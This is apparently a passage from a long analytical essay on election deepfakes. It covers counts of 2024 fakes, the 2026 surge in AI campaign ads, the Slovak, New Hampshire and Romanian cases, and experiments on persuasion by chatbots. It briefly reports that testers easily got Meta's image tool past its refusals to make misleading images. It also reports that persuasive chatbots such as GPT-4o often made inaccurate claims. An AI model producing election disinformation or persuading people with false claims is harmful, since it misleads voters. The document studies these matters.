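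Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should require far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

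Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. In AI policy, researchers would supply *p* and elected officials would judge *C* and *L*, which is an attractive division of labour. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% is accepting a hypothesis about the probability, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

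Heather Douglas developed the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Some slides were borderline, and counting those as tumours raises more false alarms, while counting them as healthy misses more real dangers. An official who sees only the final figure cannot undo that choice. Douglas argues that the consequences of error can properly affect how much evidence scientists require, but are never evidence that a claim is true.

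People who test AI systems make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets at a dangerous task and whether a half-correct answer counts as a success. A tester who worries about missed warnings will allow more attempts and count half-correct answers, while one who worries about false alarms will be stricter on both. If the tester publishes only "passed" or "failed", a legislator cannot tell which worry influenced the result. Publishing the raw scores and the scoring rules at least lets people who weigh the two errors differently set their own threshold.

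## How many election deepfakes were found

Several groups tried to count the deepfakes in the 2024 elections and found fewer than many experts had warned of. Their totals range from 27 to about 1,500, largely because they counted different things. Some listed incidents journalists had already reported, while others counted how many false claims in a collection involved AI. In 2026, researchers also began adding up US campaigns' spending on AI-made advertisements, and the total rose very fast.

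### Lists of known cases

WIRED magazine kept a list of known uses of AI for political content in the 2024 elections around the world. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They counted a fake clip of a candidate saying something they never said as deceptive, but not a parody or a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question. Campaigns and their supporters accounted for 22 of the entries, and in 19 of those they seemed only to want better campaign material. Some uses were plainly good. Journalists in Venezuela had AI presenters read the news so that the government could not punish a human presenter, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis spoke to voters through a clone of his own voice.

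Four of the entries were financial scams that used a politician's face. Excluding those, there were 35 attempts at political deception, a very small number for a year of elections worldwide. WIRED had also wrongly included a video that used a hired actor and no AI.

For each deceptive item, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. This estimate of marginal risk over older tools is convincing for a single fake, but less so for someone who wants many different ones. At $300 each, 10,000 clips would cost $3 million to make without AI, whereas the magician who cloned President Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said the job took 20 minutes and cost $1. Nobody in the WIRED list seems to have tried anything on the scale of 10,000 clips, and Kapoor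 and Narayanan think that spreading a fake was always harder than making one.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, produced the lowest of the well-known counts, often reported as 27 items in European elections. According to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections*, 16 were viral cases in the UK general election of July 2024 and 11 came from the French and European Parliament elections combined. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that the institute's researchers had followed published reports of AI use in the UK campaign. The count therefore includes only fakes that spread widely and that someone wrote about, and nobody knows how many other fakes were attempted.

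An earlier study by the same institute counted elections instead of items. It found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or 17%, according to TechInformed. That sounds much more alarming than 27 items, though an election could presumably be counted because of very few fakes.

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), a team led from Northwestern University, documented their US collection much more fully in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They gathered 414 items from a database at Purdue University, fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and Google alerts for the word "deepfake". They dropped 106 from outside their study period of May to December 2024, 59 that had gone offline, and 18 that came from ordinary websites or platforms with too few entries to analyse. That left 231 items, of which 169 were images,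 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

These were spread unevenly over the campaign. On the median day the team recorded none, while the six busiest days, all between 14 and 20 August, account for 149 of the 231. Postiglione and colleagues link the burst to the Democratic National Convention, held that month. Another possible explanation is that Elon Musk's company xAI released an image generator for its chatbot Grok on 13 August. Musk is the third most common subject in the collection, after Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. CTech's *AI deepfakes fail to disrupt elections in 2024* reports that the Financial Times found something similar in community comments on X, where mentions of deepfakes reached 4% around a Grok launch but only about 2% on the day of the US election.

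In the week before that election, the Northwestern team recorded no deepfake that targeted figures from only one party. Forgers may have lost interest as the vote approached. It seems at least as likely that reporters and fact-checkers, who supplied most of the team's material, covered fakes when a new tool made them a novelty and then moved on to other work.

The Purdue database includes posts by ordinary users as well as campaigns, and goes back to 2017. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025), a Brookings Institution article, puts its size at just under 500 examples, while CTech gives 1,526. One figure may count incidents and the other separate pieces of media. *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024), a PolitiFact article that drew on interviews with the Purdue researchers, reports that most of the incidents were satire.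 But CTech puts satire and entertainment together at 36.4%, and disinformation or political manipulation at 24.2%. In both accounts, deliberate political deception made up a minority of the cases.

### Why the lists are so short

Babwah Brennen and the other two Brookings writers work at New York University, where they had tried to build a comprehensive archive. They joined with the American Association of Political Consultants so that campaigns could send in their own AI material. Very few did, perhaps because consultants know that voters dislike AI material. The team then turned to Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads. Both companies label ads that contain AI material, but the label did not appear in the data that researchers can download, so research assistants had to open the ads and look for a small grey line of text reading "digitally created".

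After several months of this they had 71 examples. Babwah Brennen and colleagues reported that the lists kept by WIRED, the news site Rest of World and the German Marshall Fund also had fewer than 100 entries each, though Kapoor and Narayanan counted 133 in the German Marshall Fund's list. The NYU team had warned early on that fears about AI and the 2024 election rested on very little evidence. After the election it was just as critical of people who announced that AI had not mattered, because they also had very little evidence.

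I find it hard to argue with this as a comment on the totals.

A team that has to find AI ads by opening them one at a time will run out of time before it has checked them all, so its count will be incomplete. This criticism applies less to studies that count how many of a set of false claims involved AI, because they do not need a complete list.

### AI's share of false claims

The News Literacy Project, a US education charity, catalogued viral falsehoods in any form about the 2024 presidential race. Partway through the campaign, its *Track the trends* reported that 45 of 672 examples (7%) used AI. CTech later reported 52 of 945 (5.5%), and the charity's closing article, *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, gives 6% of 941. If the first two figures are comparable, only 7 of the last 273 falsehoods involved AI, so AI's share was falling as the vote approached.

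Most people who spread falsehoods did not use a fake. The charity's largest category, with 147 entries, was "sheer assertion", a claim made without evidence. Others reused an old photograph or trimmed a real video. Kapoor and Narayanan report that such "cheap fakes", made without AI, outnumbered AI fakes in this collection by seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one.

Meta published a still lower share. Nick Clegg, then its president for global affairs, wrote that AI content on elections, politics and social topics came to less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation, as Tuquero reported in 2024. That total includes misinformation on every subject, such as false health advice, so the figure is not AI's share of election misinformation, although people often repeat it as that. If half of the misinformation had nothing to do with politics, AI's share of the political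 half could have been nearly twice as high. Meta also chose the measure and had an interest in a low figure.

The News Literacy Project's figure is therefore the more useful one, and even a fairly large error in it would not change the finding that most of the falsehoods did not involve AI. Suppose that its staff recognised only one in four of the AI fakes that went viral, but caught every falsehood of other kinds. There would then have been 208 AI fakes among 1,101 falsehoods, or 19%.

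### What the counts leave out

All these figures include only fakes that somebody noticed and recognised as AI. Postiglione and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see into private networks, so a clip that travelled only through family group chats would be absent from their data. Clumsy fakes are also more likely to enter a database than convincing ones, which may partly explain why CTech describes much of the 2024 material as very crude, sometimes with the AI tool's logo still visible. CTech takes the crudeness as a sign that amateurs made the material, which may also be right.

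AI-generated text is even harder to detect, because it has no equivalent of the extra finger that voters can sometimes spot in a picture. The NYU archive has one reported case, a voter pamphlet drafted with a language model. Stockwell mentions fake accounts that amplified a party's ideas during the UK campaign. There were probably many more cases, but none of the counts can be used to estimate how many.

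Stockwell points out that fewer fact-checkers and election officials also watch local races, and that voters may be more open-minded about candidates they know little about. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the races where a fake might be most likely to work.

Some fakes also go offline before researchers can study them. The Northwestern team could not use 59 items for this reason, and another 45 of its 231 became unavailable before it could record how many people had reacted to them. Platforms had removed some of these posts, and users had deleted others or made them private. A researcher who starts looking a year after an election will therefore find fewer fakes than one who looked during the campaign.

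Even a complete list of fakes would not show how many people saw them. The deepfakes in the Northwestern collection from 21 July 2024 averaged 79.9 million views, yet each counts the same as one that hardly anybody opened. In a British survey that CTech cites, 5.7% of people said they had encountered a political deepfake. That would be around three million adults, while the Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases there during the general election. The two results are compatible, since one viral clip can reach millions. However, survey respondents cannot report a deepfake that fooled them, and they may report a real video that they mistook for a fake.

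People often mistook real material for AI-generated content in 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 300 social media posts that discussed AI and the US election. In 52% of cases, according to CTech, users got the origin of the content wrong, often by calling real material AI-generated. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate whose profile picture looked edited was abused online after rumours that the candidate was an AI invention. Some politicians also blamed AI for real material. Trump falsely claimed that a genuine crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. These were attempts to collect the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. Counts of deepfakes leave out such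 claims because no deepfake was involved.

The counts are also less independent than they look. The Northwestern team took part of its sample from Purdue, and nearly all the counts relied on the press and fact-checkers. If fact-checkers overlooked some type of fake, it will be missing from all of those lists, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate methods would be.

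Most of these problems make the totals too low. Estimates of AI's share of misinformation could be too low or too high. Fact-checkers may miss good AI fakes, but they may also favor AI fakes as newsworthy and pass over routine misleading captions. The 2024 evidence is good enough to rule out a very large number of AI fakes in public view, but not a substantial amount of AI text or of AI material in private channels.

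The counts also don't measure how many people wanted to make such fakes. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the main US candidates, Tuquero reported. Many were surely jokes. The refusals were also inconsistent. PolitiFact's testers easily got Meta's tool to produce images that could have supported the false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

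### The surge in campaign advertising

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that has long tracked political advertising on US television, began publishing figures on AI ads during the 2026 midterm campaign. It finds these ads through news reports and AI disclaimers, and its staff flag others that appear to contain AI material. Its estimates of the money spent on showing each ad come from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm.

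The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and an update in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Two news articles, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), reported the October figures. The highest total dates from after the election. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short notice at the journalism site Nieman Lab, credits it to Loreben Tuquero's reporting for Poynter, the institute that owns PolitiFact.

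| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% (see below) |

For the whole 2024 cycle, Wesleyan identified less than $50,000 of such spending. The final 2026 figure is more than 3,000 times as high.

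Deck describes the 90% figure as a share of ads, but it fits better as a share of spending. To raise the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90% after 11 October, Republican groups would have had to release about 200 new AI ads in just over three weeks while everyone else released none. Their share of spending was already 88% in October, so it would have had to rise by only two percentage points. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters' more favorable view of AI explains the imbalance.

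Wesleyan described its AI tracking as a new line of work in May 2026, so researchers may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. But even if they missed 99% of the AI spending in 2024, and the real figure was $5 million, spending would still have grown 37-fold. The growth within 2026 is less certain. Wesleyan's staff had only just begun to check ads for themselves in May, and by September they were finding some that no journalist had reported, so better searching probably accounts for part of the rise from 33 ads to 164.

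Campaigns also spend more overall as an election approaches. In late May, total advertising in the congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion, and AI ads made up about 1% of it. By the end of October, the total for the cycle had passed $7 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). Even the post-election figure of $187 million for AI ads is less than 3% of that. The share spent on AI ads therefore roughly doubled or tripled within a few months, but at least 97% of the money still went to ads in which nobody had detected AI.

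Undetected use of AI must be considerable. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the political consultants' association, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that work is drafting scripts, cutting voiceovers or writing fundraising emails, which leaves no visible trace in an ad. But the dollar figures can overstate AI's role, because Wesleyan counts the full cost of showing an ad even if AI made only a small part of it. Rogelberg notes that this part can be as minor as a substitute for stock footage of a handshake.

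### Open advertising and covert deception

Most of the warnings before 2024 concerned fakes of unknown origin that would deceive voters shortly before they voted. The Biden robocall was of this type, as were the AI images that a network linked to the Russian government posted on Facebook pages aimed at British voters. The midterm figures instead cover paid advertisements on television, streaming services and websites, most of them from candidates, parties and political groups that wanted to be seen.

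Knowing who paid for an ad lets voters and candidates hold someone responsible for it. When Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad with an AI version of his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, Talarico could accuse Paxton's campaign of lying. A voter who receives an anonymous recording has nobody to hold responsible, and the candidate it imitates may not hear about it until after the vote.

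An openly sponsored ad can still deceive. Paxton's ad also had the artificial Talarico deliver an invented monologue on God and gender, and viewers who knew who had paid for it might still have thought the words were real. Most of the AI ads Wesleyan found carried no label to correct that impression. Other ads are harder to mistake for real recordings. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, in which Talarico appears in a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. It drew millions of views, and presumably few viewers thought Talarico had recorded it, though they may have come away with a false idea of his positions.

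Under Kapoor and Narayanan's test, Paxton's ad would probably count as deceptive and the song as parody. The Wesleyan totals combine both kinds with ads that merely contain an artificial handshake, so they don't show how much of the $187 million paid for deceptive ads. Voters seem to care about the distinction. In a poll Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

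Most of the evidence on covert fakes after 2024 describes what kinds there were, not how many. CETaS, the Turing Institute's centre for security research, found that people used AI in the 2025 elections for financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and disinformation that had become more sophisticated and harder to debunk. This suggests the problem was getting worse, but does not show by how much. We cannot estimate the number of covert fakes from the rise in open advertising, because a campaign that puts its name on an AI ad has different incentives from someone who hides.

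The low counts of 2024 were accurate enough about what people could see that year, and Casado could reasonably cite 2024 against predictions of an immediate flood of deepfakes. But those counts were a poor guide to the next election. A legislator who concluded in November 2024 that US campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising would have been right, yet by late May 2026 Wesleyan had already found nearly 400 times as much spending on ads that used it.

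## Whether deepfakes changed any election

Nobody has yet shown that a deepfake changed who won an election. People most often cite cases from Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania. Investigators have learned a lot about how each campaign of deception was run, but very little about its effect on votes.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The clip was crude, with a still picture and subtitles to make up for the poor sound. It came out during the period before the vote when the law bars Slovak media from discussing the campaign. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

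*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the clip spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it on Telegram just after noon from a private account whose owner nobody has identified. About 13,000 people saw it there. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook around three, where it drew about 50,000 views. The police issued a warning within about an hour, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published a debunking shortly before ten that night. In all, the clip had more than 100,000 views on Facebook and 30,000 on Instagram, plus an unknown number by email and private message.

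Commentators suspected that the clip had swung the election because Šimečka had been ahead in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, answer that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. A simpler objection is that pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted, so the polls would already include any votes the clip had changed, and the gap between an exit poll and the result measures the pollsters' error.

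Polls from before the clip are more useful. Eight finished in the ten days before it appeared, and Smer led in six. Smer's average lead across all eight was 2.6 points, and it won by 5.0. Polls often miss by 2.4 points, so these neither show that the clip had an effect nor rule out an effect of a point or two.

The clip almost certainly did not decide which party came first. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes. Each voter who switches between two parties changes the gap by two, so the clip would have had to make about 74,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to put Smer in first place. That is more than half the number of recorded views on Facebook and Instagram, and many of those viewers must have supported Fico already.

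The clip's influence on who governed is harder to rule out. Fico's coalition won 79 of the 150 seats, including ten for the Slovak National Party, which cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by about 19,000 votes. If that party had missed the threshold, Fico's other two parties would have had about 73 seats, three short of a majority. The clip could therefore have decided the government by bringing the Slovak National Party about 19,000 votes, or one for every seven recorded views. That would be an extraordinary effect for a crude recording, and nobody has any evidence of it, but it would require a quarter as many voters as changing which party came first.

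De Nadal and Jančárik think the deepfake gets too much credit for Fico's win. Pro-Kremlin websites had operated in Slovakia for over a decade, many Slovaks felt an old affinity with Russia, and only 18% trusted their government before the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the clip played a key role by rousing disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because the data were lacking. CEDMO, a Central European observatory of digital media, reports in *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* that 53% of Slovaks in its survey believed the elections could be manipulated. Those people were ready to believe the clip, but many would have had little reason to change their vote after hearing it.

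### New Hampshire, January 2024

On the evening of 21 January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice. It urged them to skip the Democratic primary two days later and "save your vote" for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and his father paid a magician $150 on his behalf for the recording. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

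Kramer made the calls appear to come from the phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who, as Fortune (2024) reported, was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Confused recipients began calling Sullivan back at 6:17 that evening, and eleven had called by about eight. One woman said President Biden had called her, so the clone fooled at least one person. Sullivan left dinner and spent that night and the next day correcting the message.

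*New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) recounts that Biden won as a write-in candidate. He won by tens of thousands of votes, so the robocalls would not have changed the winner even if each one had kept a different supporter at home. They may still have kept some people from voting.

The number was probably small. The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) describes another company's trial of AI calls, in which fewer than one person in ten picked up, and most of those who answered one campaign's calls hung up within seconds. But Kramer's message also went to voicemail, so it may have reached more people. A researcher with his call list could use public records of who voted to compare turnout among the people he called with turnout among similar Democrats he did not call. That comparison would be much better evidence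 of the calls' effect than the result of the primary is.

The court cases do not settle the matter either, because neither court had to determine how many people stayed home. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, after his lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll the national party had not sanctioned. The League of Women Voters won a federal civil suit against him, but says it won by default because he never appeared.

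### Romania, December 2024

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had taken seriously, had come first with about 23% of the vote. People often list the case alongside elections in which deepfakes circulated, and the court did mention undisclosed use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign.

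The intelligence documents that Romania's president had released two days earlier mostly described other methods: some 25,000 TikTok accounts acting together, influencers who promoted Georgescu without disclosing that they were paid, and campaign spending he had not declared. No deepfake was central to the case. Software may have run some of the accounts, and TikTok's recommendation system, itself a kind of AI, helped spread the videos. But people could have bought influence this way before voice cloning existed, so the case is weak evidence about the danger of convincing fakes.

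The court annulled the election because it found that the contest had been unfair. It could reach that finding without knowing how many voters the videos had persuaded, so the annulment does not show that the campaign changed the result.

### The 2026 midterms

By 2026, AI attack ads were a normal part of American campaigns. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes October ads that showed defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Republican groups paid for most of the AI ads, and Republicans lost heavily. Texas Democrat James Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, and Ken Paxton's campaign had shown him drawing in a Bible with a crayon, but he won his Senate race.

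NPR concluded in a headline that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. The results are good evidence that running many fakes against a candidate does not reliably make that candidate lose, but they cannot show that the ads had no effect.

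Talarico might have won by more without the ads. Campaigns also spend the most on attacking opponents who could win, so heavily targeted candidates are often strong. The national swing against the Republicans would have helped Talarico whether or not the ads worked, which makes the comparison even harder.

If Talarico's win proved that AI ads fail, Indonesia's presidential election would prove that they work. NPR (2024) reported that the political party Golkar used AI to recreate Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, in a video endorsing its candidates. Soon afterwards, Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency.

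Some ads may even help the candidate they attack. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Axios that people on both the left and the right distrust AI (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). She thought Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes. If an ad persuades some voters and drives away as many others, it changes votes but not the margin.

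### Why small effects are hard to see

Suppose 5% of voters encounter a deepfake and 2% of those switch candidates because of it. Then one voter in a thousand switches. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points.

No ordinary poll could detect a deepfake's effect if it changed the gap between two candidates by 0.2 points. In a poll of 1,000 people, chance alone can shift that gap by about six points in either direction. To have a good chance of detecting the change, a pollster would need two perfectly random samples of about four million people each, one taken before the fake appeared and one after.

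Yet 0.2 points can decide a close race. In November 2024 Adam Gray won a California seat in the US House of Representatives by 187 votes out of about 211,000. A 0.2-point shift in that race would have been about 420 votes.

Researchers who find no evidence of an effect can therefore conclude little more than that there was probably no large effect. If 40% of voters had seen a deepfake and 5% of those had switched candidates, the margin would have moved by four points, and a jump of that size within a few days would probably have shown up in several polls. VICE (2024) reported that the Alan Turing Institute had found almost no evidence that AI affected that year's European elections, and went further by concluding that AI propaganda was still too poor to make much difference. The institute's finding is compatible with that conclusion, but also with a small effect that nobody could measure.

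Comparing people who saw a deepfake with people who didn't is a poor way to measure its effect on voters, because the two groups differ in other ways. People who see political deepfakes online probably follow politics more closely and have firmer opinions. Researchers also lack a reliable estimate of how many people saw one.

A campaign could measure the effect of an AI ad much better by showing it in some randomly chosen districts and an ordinary ad in others, then comparing the votes, but nobody can run such a trial on an anonymous fake that appears two days before an election.

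### Explanations for the small visible effect

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a forger's main obstacles are distribution and demand, because a forgery has to reach people who want it. The Slovak clip fits this account well. Marček posted it on both Facebook and his own Telegram channel, and he had a much larger audience on Facebook. The Facebook post drew about 50,000 views, while hardly anyone saw the same recording on Telegram.

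De Nadal and Jančárik are wary of taking this argument too far. Studies that find people see little misinformation tend to cover few countries and only the public parts of the internet, while propagandists are moving to encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In a country like Slovakia, where few people trust the news, more people may look for alternatives. An unknown forger would struggle to reach many people alone, but well-known politicians can share the fake with their own audiences, as Harabin and Marček did.

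Forgers who could already mislead voters with cheap fakes made without AI also gained little from AI. This explains why deepfakes added little harm, but it doesn't show that misinformation in general has little effect.

Another explanation is that fakes mostly reach people who already agree with them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that campaigns make AI videos less for undecided voters than for online influencers who already like the candidate. The videos may then bring in followers and donations without winning many votes. But fakes might still make existing supporters more likely to vote, as *The Mobilising Effect* proposes for Slovakia.

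The weakness of the tools probably mattered less. The Slovak police judged the recording too unconvincing to justify a criminal investigation, yet it had well over 100,000 views. By 2026 the tools were much better and campaigns were spending thousands of times as much on AI ads, but the ads still had no visible effect on election results. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that poor quality was the main obstacle in 2024, although the 2026 evidence concerns ads with a known sponsor rather than anonymous fakes.

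The 2024 US presidential result was also clear. Kamala Harris would have needed at least Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to win, and Donald Trump carried Pennsylvania by 1.7 points. To change the outcome, fakes would have had to move the margin there by more than eight times as much as in the example above. The size of the margin helps explain why deepfakes did not decide the presidency, but we can't tell from it whether they moved any votes. The same amount of deception could have mattered much more in a closer election.

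### Whether prevention worked

Deepfakes did no obvious serious harm in the election, but this could be because the warnings were wrong or because people heeded them in time. PolitiFact reported that sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that the federal agency supporting election officials published a toolkit to help them communicate amid fabricated information. AI companies blocked requests for images of candidates, and prosecutors charged Kramer months before the November vote.

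If the laws made the difference, fakes should have been more common and more effective where no such laws applied. Comparing similar states with and without them would be a fair test. There are already reasons to doubt that the laws made the difference. Many of them only required labels on AI material close to an election, and an anonymous forger would ignore that requirement. Researchers also found few influential fakes in Britain and the rest of Europe, where the rules were different.

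The companies' restrictions are more likely to have prevented some deepfakes. If xAI's release of an image generator with few restrictions caused the burst of deepfakes in August 2024, then easier access increased the number of fakes. But the number soon fell while the generator was still available, so most people seem to have lost interest on their own.

Quick corrections may also have limited the damage. Facebook flagged the Slovak clip on the day it appeared, but the published totals do not show how many people had seen it by then. Hourly figures showing a sharp fall in new views after the warning would suggest that it helped, especially if similar clips without a warning kept spreading.

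Kramer's case may also help test whether prosecution deterred imitators in 2024. If it did, his acquittal the next year should have encouraged some of them, though the $6 million fine would still have been a deterrent. The rise in AI advertising in 2026 doesn't show whether the acquittal had this effect, because the people behind those ads did not hide who they were.

That rise shows the restraint of 2024 was temporary, at least for open advertising. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that AI attack ads were everywhere and that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI, though they did not have to. Campaigns used AI freely in 2026 without any visible effect on who won, so rules against such ads probably did not prevent a large effect in 2024. The question is still open for anonymous fakes. Companies and prosecutors may have stopped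 a few harmful ones, but there is little sign that they stopped a large number.

### Distrust of genuine material

Deepfakes could damage elections without changing any votes. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries more about the liar's dividend, which lets liars dismiss real evidence as fake, than about AI-made media duping people. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who studies knowledge, added that a fake can leave an emotional impression even on viewers who recognise it. In the NPR report on the 2024 elections, one interviewee thought that people faced with so much polluted information "just started to give up".

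These are informed opinions, but nobody has measured the effect well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that social media users often misjudged whether material was real, but it had no comparable sample from before the tools became common, so its finding cannot show that people have become worse at telling the difference. Many people also distrusted the news and their governments long before they heard of deepfakes.

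De Nadal and Jančárik describe a related danger, that politicians will share a fake and claim to believe it is real. Such a claim is very hard to disprove. According to CEDMO, when the Slovak police questioned Marček about the clip, he said he did not know what a deepfake was.

Surveys of trust before and after an election would not isolate the effect of a deepfake either. Slovaks' confidence in their institutions rose after the 2023 vote, which critics attributed to growing support for the new government. If confidence had fallen instead, blaming the deepfake would have been as hasty as crediting it with the rise.

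All the relevant Slovak parties accepted the result, including Republika, which had campaigned on fears of fraud and missed the threshold for parliament by only a quarter of a percentage point. That is mildly reassuring, but Progressive Slovakia, the party the recording implicated in rigging the vote, lost. If it had won, its opponents could have used the recording to dispute the result.

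## Experiments on how far AI content moves voters

Experimenters randomly assign who encounters AI content, so they can attribute any later difference between the groups to it. This lets them measure effects far too small to show in an election result. The largest recent experiments have tested chatbots that argue with people, while experiments on deepfakes are mostly older.

### Arguments with a chatbot

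Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model that tried to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

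Reading a 200-word message from an AI model shifted participants' opinions, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.6 points more. A month after participants chatted with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, but it found none from interaction either. The British result on interaction is more convincing, because a smaller experiment can easily miss a three-point difference.

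The claims were often wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet a model they told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one they simply told to use facts. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims quickly, and a model could in principle persuade people with accurate claims.

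People may change their view of a policy more readily than their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested candidate choice before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 6,000 people took part (Polskie Radio, 2025). Each talked to a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates, and they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the best-known result, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in the previous two presidential elections (AEI, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*).

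Because a voter can rate a candidate 3.9 points higher and still vote for the opponent, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also measured how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a chat with a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a chat with a pro-Trump one. In Canada, Mark Carney gained 5.0 points from the chatbot supporting him. Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2 from his, but only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Some of the larger figures from these experiments, such as 9.5 points in Poland, compare people who talked to rival chatbots, so they combine the effects of both chatbots. The effects may have been smallest in the United States because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates. Roughly a third of the effect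 lasted more than a month.

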